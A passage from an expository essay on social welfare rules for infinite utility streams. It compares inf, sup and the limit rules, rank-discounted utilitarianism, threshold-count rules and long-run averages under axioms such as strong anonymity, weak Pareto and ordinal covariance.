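Other theorems yield some of the same rules without Chambers's conditions. In *Rawlsian equity and generalised utilitarianism with an infinite population*, Lauwers (1996) used anonymity to characterize the inf rule and strong Pareto to characterize the discounted sum. He also connected each rule with an assumption about measuring well-being. The inf rule is compatible with ordinal level comparability, under which only comparisons of levels are meaningful, as with Chambers's ordinal covariance. The discounted sum is compatible with cardinal unit comparability, under which gains and losses are comparable but each generation's scale can have its own zero point.

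Changing one generation's zero point can reverse a ranking by inf. Inf ranks (0, 1, 1, ...) below (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...). If the first generation's scale shifts up by 1, the streams become (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...), and inf ranks the first higher. A discounted sum would rank both pairs the same way, because the shift adds the same amount to each stream's total.

In *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*, Sakai (2016) points to a lemma in Lauwers's paper that covers a wider class of rankings. If a ranking satisfies strong anonymity, continuity, a weak Pareto axiom and an axiom that links finitely many generations with infinitely many, it depends only on the inf and sup of each stream. The lemma does not determine how to weigh the two, so ranking streams by the midpoint of their inf and sup remains possible.

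Sakai's own results lead to the limit rules. He replaces the linking axiom with "weak non-substitution", which says that a stream does not become worse if the first generation loses any amount and all later generations gain at least some fixed amount. The other conditions are finite anonymity, continuity and uniform Pareto, which requires a strict preference if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Sakai proves that a complete ranking satisfies all four exactly when it can be represented by a continuous, increasing function that does not depend on the early generations and equals the ordinary limit for every stream that has one.

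The proof shows that changing the utilities of finitely many early generations does not affect a stream's ranking. Weak non-substitution lets a planner sacrifice the first generation for a small gain to all the others. By finite anonymity, the planner can move another generation into first place and repeat the step, so any finite number of generations can be sacrificed this way. A stream is therefore strictly better whenever all generations from some date on gain at least a fixed amount, whatever happens before. Now suppose two streams differ only in their first s generations and one is strictly better. By continuity, it stays better if the later generations of the other stream all gain a small enough fixed amount. But that gain also makes the other stream strictly better, which is a contradiction, so the two original streams must be equally good.

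If the ranking is also strongly anonymous, Sakai shows that it depends only on lim inf and lim sup. Compare

(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...)  
(0, ½, 1, 0, ½, 1, ...)  
(0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...)

The top and bottom streams are reorderings of each other, so they tie. The middle stream lies between them for every generation, so it ties with both, and its recurring level of ½ does not affect the ranking.

Lauwers's class and Sakai's do not overlap. The streams (0, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 0, 0, ...) have the same inf and the same sup, so every ranking in Lauwers's class treats them as equally good. Their limits are 1 and 0, so every ranking in Sakai's class prefers the first. Lauwers's class contains inf and sup, and Sakai's contains lim inf and lim sup. Ordinal covariance leaves only these two rules in each class because it excludes every compromise between the extremes. Reinforcement does not separate the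 two classes. Unlike Lauwers and Sakai, Chambers assumes neither continuity nor anonymity.

A planner who values additivity over ordinal covariance would choose differently within Sakai's first, larger class. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) both have lim inf 0, but their sum has lim inf 1. Linear functions that extend the ordinary limit avoid this, though Sakai notes that their existence depends on the axiom of choice. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) studies fully additive extensions of the long-run average and derives upper and lower bounds on the value they can give each stream.

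Sakai concludes that under his conditions "it is impossible to respect finite generations". This conclusion depends heavily on weak non-substitution. The inf rule satisfies finite anonymity, uniform Pareto and continuity, and a single generation can determine its value. It violates only weak non-substitution, since it ranks (0, 2, 2, ...) below (1, 1, 1, ...). Arrow objected to extreme sacrifices by the first generation, but under weak non-substitution a ranking can never count such a sacrifice as a change for the worse if it brings a permanent gain. Someone who shares Arrow's objection therefore has a reason to reject both the axiom and the two limit rules.

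## What the four rules overlook, and rules that give up one of Chambers's conditions

The four rules can miss an improvement even when every generation gains. Compare

(1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...)  
(0, 0, 0, 0, ...)

Every generation is better off in the upper stream, but inf, lim inf and lim sup give both streams the value 0. Sup ranks this pair correctly, but it gives both (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) the value 1, even though every generation is better off in the second. So all four rules violate weak Pareto when utilities range over the interval from 0 to 1.

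In both examples the gains shrink towards zero. If every generation gains at least some fixed amount ε, each of the four values rises by at least ε. Ordinal covariance implies that adding ε to every utility adds ε to the value, and monotonicity implies that gains beyond ε cannot lower it.

The failure is not peculiar to these rules. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel found a stream that one can reorder so that every generation gains. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, give a version with bounded utilities:

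(2/3, 1/3, 3/4, 1/4, 4/5, 1/5, ...)  
(3/4, 2/3, 4/5, 1/3, 5/6, 1/4, ...)

The lower stream contains exactly the same numbers as the upper one but gives every generation more. Strong anonymity requires a tie, which weak Pareto forbids, so no strongly anonymous ranking of these streams can satisfy weak Pareto, whether or not it is complete.

### When gains cannot shrink to nothing

If utilities are whole numbers from 0 up, any gain is at least 1, so all four rules satisfy weak Pareto on bounded streams. Lauwers mentions the minimum and lim inf as examples. The minimum also satisfies weak Pareto on unbounded streams, but lim inf does not, because it is infinite for both (1, 2, 3, ...) and (2, 3, 4, ...).

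When the levels are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, inf violates weak Pareto, as the first example showed, but sup satisfies it. Every stream built from these levels has a best-off generation, and if that generation gains, the sup rises. Both sets of levels pass the test in Dubey and Mitra's theorem, since neither contains a subset ordered like the integers. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that this test is equivalent to requiring every non-empty subset of the levels to have a lowest or a highest member.

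Their extension of the theorem covers cases in which finitely many generations may fail to gain. Inf fails in these cases even when utilities are whole numbers, since it gives (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 2, 2, ...) the same value. The function that Dubey and Laguzzi construct for the levels 1, 2, 3, ... gives a higher value to the stream with fewer generations at level 1. If the counts at level 1 are equal and finite, the stream with fewer generations at level 2 gets the higher value, and so on. If the comparison reaches a level at which both streams have infinitely many generations, they get the same value.

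### How many generations do well

Giving 99 of every 100 generations utility 1 and the rest 0 seems far better than giving 1 of every 100 utility 1 and the rest 0. But sup and lim sup give both streams the value 1, and inf and lim inf give both the value 0, because none of the four rules depends on the share of generations at each utility level. For streams of zeros and ones, sup is 1 if at least one generation has 1, and lim sup is 1 if infinitely many do. Inf is 0 if at least one generation has 0, and lim inf is 0 if infinitely many do.

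The main argument for accepting these ties is an argument for strong anonymity. Asheim and colleagues treat the entries of a stream as people instead of generations. Climate policy affects who is born and how many people live in each generation, so the person in fourth place under one policy is usually not the person in fourth place under another. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, compare a future whose first generation has three members with one whose first generation has four. The fourth entry belongs to the second generation in one list and to the first in the other. If the places in the list have no meaning, reordering the list should not change its ranking.

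Asheim and colleagues also derive strong anonymity from an assumption about what a planner can observe. Suppose the planner sees the levels of well-being but not who has them. Each stream is then consistent with many states of the world, and ranking x at least as high as y means that every state consistent with x is at least as good as every state consistent with y. For x to be at least as good as itself, all the states consistent with it must be equally good, so it cannot matter who has which level. If the order in which one lists the people doesn't matter either, every reordering of a stream is as good as the original.

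Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, objects that anonymity should also mean equal treatment of equally large groups. In a finite society it does, because reordering people never changes a group's share of the population. In an infinite sequence, the natural counterpart of this share is the asymptotic density, the limit of the group's share among the first t generations as t grows. An infinite reordering can change a group's density from 0 to 1.

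His example uses two streams. In stream a, every generation has utility 1,000,000 except generations 10, 100, 1,000, ..., which have 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... In stream b, generations 10, 100, 1,000, ... have 1,000,000, and the others have 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... Almost every generation has 1,000,000 in a, but almost none does in b. All four rules still rank the streams equally, because b is a reordering of a.

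Lauwers accepts that density is irrelevant for a set of people in no particular order. Asheim and colleagues accept that if the same people exist under both policies, with 100 in each generation, it is hard to call the 99 percent and 1 percent streams equally good. They still disagree about how much weight a planner should give to dates when identities and population sizes vary. The argument from unobservable identities seems incomplete. A planner who cannot know who will be alive in the year 3000 might still know that 99 percent of them will live well, and that percentage doesn't depend on matching people across policies.

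### Choices about the far future

Suppose a disaster already under way will leave one generation at 0, the lowest possible level, whatever anyone does. Inf then gives every available future the value 0, so under this rule there is no value in preventing later famines or making all other generations prosperous.

The limit rules give no guidance if humanity is certain to die out, because they ignore any finite stretch of history. If every generation after extinction counts as 0, both rules value all such futures at 0, whether extinction comes after ten generations or ten million. Inf also values them all at 0 if utilities are never negative. Sup can distinguish these futures, but only by their highest utility. It ranks (100, 0, 0, ...) above (99, 99, 99, ...), and once one generation has reached the highest possible level, no other generation's utility can affect the value.

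Lauwers suggests following such a rule with a second criterion that chooses among the best plans, because a strongly anonymous function usually leaves many tied. John Ferejohn and Talbot Page had proposed in 1978 that principles of equity could serve as side conditions on discounting. In the forest example, lim inf would first eliminate the plans that exhaust the forest, and discounting could then decide among plans that tie for the best permanent level. Because discounting would only break ties, a tiny permanent gain would still outweigh any temporary catastrophe.

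Adding the two criteria together avoids that. Graciela Chichilnisky characterized rules that combine a weighted sum over generations with a separate term for the long run. The long-run term in her theorem is additive but impossible to construct explicitly, and Lauwers notes that lim inf could replace it. In the earlier example, the first thousand generations live at 0 under the first plan and at 100 under the second. Lim inf ranks the first plan higher because of a permanent gain of 0.01. An equal mixture of lim inf and a discounted sum with α = 0.9862 gives the first plan about 25 and the second about 75. The mixture also satisfies strong Pareto, since the discounted sum rises whenever any generation gains. But it is not anonymous, because it treats generations differently depending on their dates.

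### Counting the worst-off

Strong anonymity by itself leaves room for more sensitivity than the four rules have. A planner might want the ranking

(1, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 0, 1, 1, ...),

so that one deprived generation is bad and two are worse. Reinforcement excludes the second preference. Ordinal covariance excludes having both, because it allows only the values 0 and 1 for these streams, and three strictly ranked streams need three values. The second-lowest rule, which gives up only reinforcement, separates one deprived generation from two but not from none. The full ranking requires giving up both conditions.

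Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim introduced in 2012, does this by discounting according to rank instead of date. Let ℓ be the lim inf of x, and list the utilities below ℓ from the lowest up as x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎, x₍₃₎, and so on. The value of x is

R(x) = u(ℓ) − (1 − β)[(u(ℓ) − u(x₍₁₎)) + β(u(ℓ) − u(x₍₂₎)) + β²(u(ℓ) − u(x₍₃₎)) + ...],

where u is a continuous increasing function and β is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket adds up the shortfalls from ℓ, with the greatest weight on the worst-off generation. If only finitely many generations are below ℓ, the sum ends with the last of them.

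Let u(v) = v and β = 1/2. The stream (5, 0, 2, 3, 2, 3, ...) has lim inf 2 and one generation below it, so its value is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. If the first generation also had 0, the value would be 2 − ½ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The three streams in the ranking above have values 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Asheim and colleagues define R(x) equivalently as the greatest lower bound of the ordinary discounted sums of all reorderings of the stream. This shows the connection with inf, which is the greatest lower bound of the first entries of those reorderings. With u(v) = v, R(x) approaches inf x as β approaches 0 and lim inf x as β approaches 1.

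Like lim inf, the rule ignores everything above ℓ, so it gives the 99 percent and 1 percent streams the same value and ranks (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) no higher than (0, 0, 0, ...). In Lauwers's example, a and b tie, but raising the third generation's utility in b from 0.75 to 0.76 makes b strictly better than a, although almost everyone in a has 1,000,000. Lauwers thinks this is hard to defend, but he has no such objection to the rule for streams that never decrease.

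### Counting generations below each threshold

In *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026) construct another complete, strongly anonymous rule, for utilities between 0 and 1. They list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in a fixed order that starts 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, 1/4. For each number, they count the generations whose utility is below it, and the count may be infinite. The better of two streams is the one with the lower count at the first number on the list where their counts differ.

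To turn this comparison into a real number, they assign each possible count (0, 1, 2, ..., ∞) its own interval between 0 and 1, in increasing order. The first count selects an interval, the second selects a smaller one inside it, and so on. The intervals shrink to a single number, and the stream's value is minus that number, so lower counts give higher values.

The rule is stationary, because removing a shared first generation changes the counts of both streams in the same way. It also satisfies restricted dominance, because a generation that falls from b to a drops below some rational number between a and b. The rule therefore disproves Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra's conjecture that no monotone, finitely anonymous social welfare function could combine stationarity with restricted dominance.

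Ordinal covariance would have made the combination impossible, since an ordinally covariant, stationary rule must ignore the first generation. The threshold-count rule violates it in the following comparison:

(0.1, 1, 1, 1, ...)  
(0.4, 0.4, 1, 1, ...)

The upper stream is better because it has one generation below 1/2, while the lower stream has two. If we rescale utilities so that 0.4 becomes 0.6 while 0.1 and 1 stay the same, the lower stream becomes (0.6, 0.6, 1, 1, ...). It then has no generation below 1/2, so the ranking flips. The rule also violates reinforcement, since combining (0, 1, 1, ...) with itself doubles every count.

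The order of the thresholds is arbitrary and affects the ranking. If the list started with 1/3, the lower stream would have been better from the beginning. The rule is also not continuous, because the value of a constant stream jumps at every rational level. It works as a counterexample, but a planner would need a reason to compare the number of generations below 1/2 before the number below 1/3.

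### The limits of strong anonymity

Rank-discounted utilitarianism counts a gain to one generation only if that generation starts below the lim inf. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, prove that no rule can be more sensitive than this under some further axioms. For gains to a single person, the 2020 version needs strong anonymity, monotonicity, continuity and a very weak transfer principle. The transfer principle requires that, at some positive rate, taking a little from a richer person to give more to a poorer one does not make things worse.

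In a stream that alternates between 0 and 1, raising one person from 0 to 1 only reorders the stream, so the gain makes no difference. By monotonicity, smaller gains between 0 and 1 make no difference either. For gains above 1, suppose it is acceptable to take δ from a richer person to give a poorer person 1. Raise one person from 1 to 1 + δ and lower another from 1 to 0. This cannot be an improvement, because reversing it is an acceptable transfer. Then raise the second person back to 1, which again makes no difference. The first person has now gained δ, but the stream is no better. Repeating these steps shows the same for any gain above 1.

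Under a fifth axiom, adding one person at some level of well-being makes things no worse exactly when adding infinitely many people at that level makes them no worse. The same holds for making things no better. Of the four rules, only inf satisfies all five axioms. Sup violates the transfer principle. Lim sup and lim inf violate the fifth axiom, because adding one person never affects them but adding infinitely many can.

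The five axioms together imply that adding people to an infinite population never makes it better. Adding a person whose well-being equals the lim inf makes no difference, and neither does raising that person's well-being. Under a rule that counts gains below the lim inf, adding a person below that level makes the population worse. Asheim and colleagues conclude that climate policy should avoid future lives with low well-being. They acknowledge that critics could take the result as further evidence that strong anonymity is too strong.

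Rank-discounting gives less weight to the second-worst-off than to the worst-off, and a utilitarian may want to weight them equally. The "Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism" of Asheim and colleagues replaces each stream with the ordered list of its utilities below the lim inf, followed by the lim inf forever if that list is finite. To compare two streams, it applies u to each utility in their lists and adds up the differences between the lists. With u(v) = v, it prefers (0, 0.9, 1, 1, ...) to (0.4, 0.4, 1, 1, ...), because the total shortfall from 1 is 1.1 in the first stream and 1.2 in the second. Rank-discounting with β = 1/2 prefers the second stream, which it values at 0.55, to the first, which it values at 0.475.

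Because it uses equal weights, the criterion cannot rank every pair of streams. The differences between two streams may form a series such as 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + ..., in which the gains and the losses each add up to infinity. The total then depends on the order of addition, so the criterion leaves the two streams unranked. It can still be useful. In *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber show that it leads to an efficient and sustainable stream in Ramsey's model of saving.

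### Long-run averages

A planner who wants the 99 percent stream to rank above the 1 percent stream has to give up strong anonymity. The long-run average, the limit of (x₁ + ... + x_T)/T as T grows, is 0.99 for the first stream and 0.01 for the second. It is also the limit of the discounted sum as the discount factor approaches 1.

*Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* shows that, among streams for which the limit exists, ranking by this average is the only complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity, continuity, uniform Pareto and two further properties. The first is that adding the same amount to the same generation's utility in both streams never changes their ranking. The second concerns a planner who can predict only the first T generations and assumes that all later ones will have the average utility of those T. If the forecast for x is at least as good as the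 forecast for y for every T from some point on, x must be at least as good as y.

The first property and finite anonymity together make the ranking indifferent to moving utility from one generation to another. In any forecast, the planner can therefore redistribute utility among the first T generations of one stream until each generation's utility differs from that of its counterpart in the other stream by the same amount. The stream with the higher average then ranks higher by uniform Pareto, and the second property extends this result from the forecasts to the full streams.

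| Rule | Ranks the 99% stream above the 1% stream | Ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 0, 1, 1, ...) | Ranks all bounded streams with utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sup, inf, lim sup, lim inf | no | no | yes |
| Second-lowest value | no | yes | yes |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | no | yes | yes |
| Threshold count | no | yes | yes |
| Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism | no | yes | no |
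| Long-run average | yes | no | no |

The average violates both ordinal covariance and reinforcement. Like the limit rules, it ignores any finite number of generations, and it gives (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) the value 0. It also does not exist for some streams. If blocks of ones and zeros alternate and each block is twice as long as the one before, the running average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3.

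One explicit way to extend the ranking to all bounded streams is to take the lim inf of the discounted sums as the discount factor approaches 1, and another is to take their lim sup. The two methods give different values for the stream of doubling blocks, whose discounted sums don't converge, so choosing between them again means choosing between a cautious and an optimistic reading of the future.
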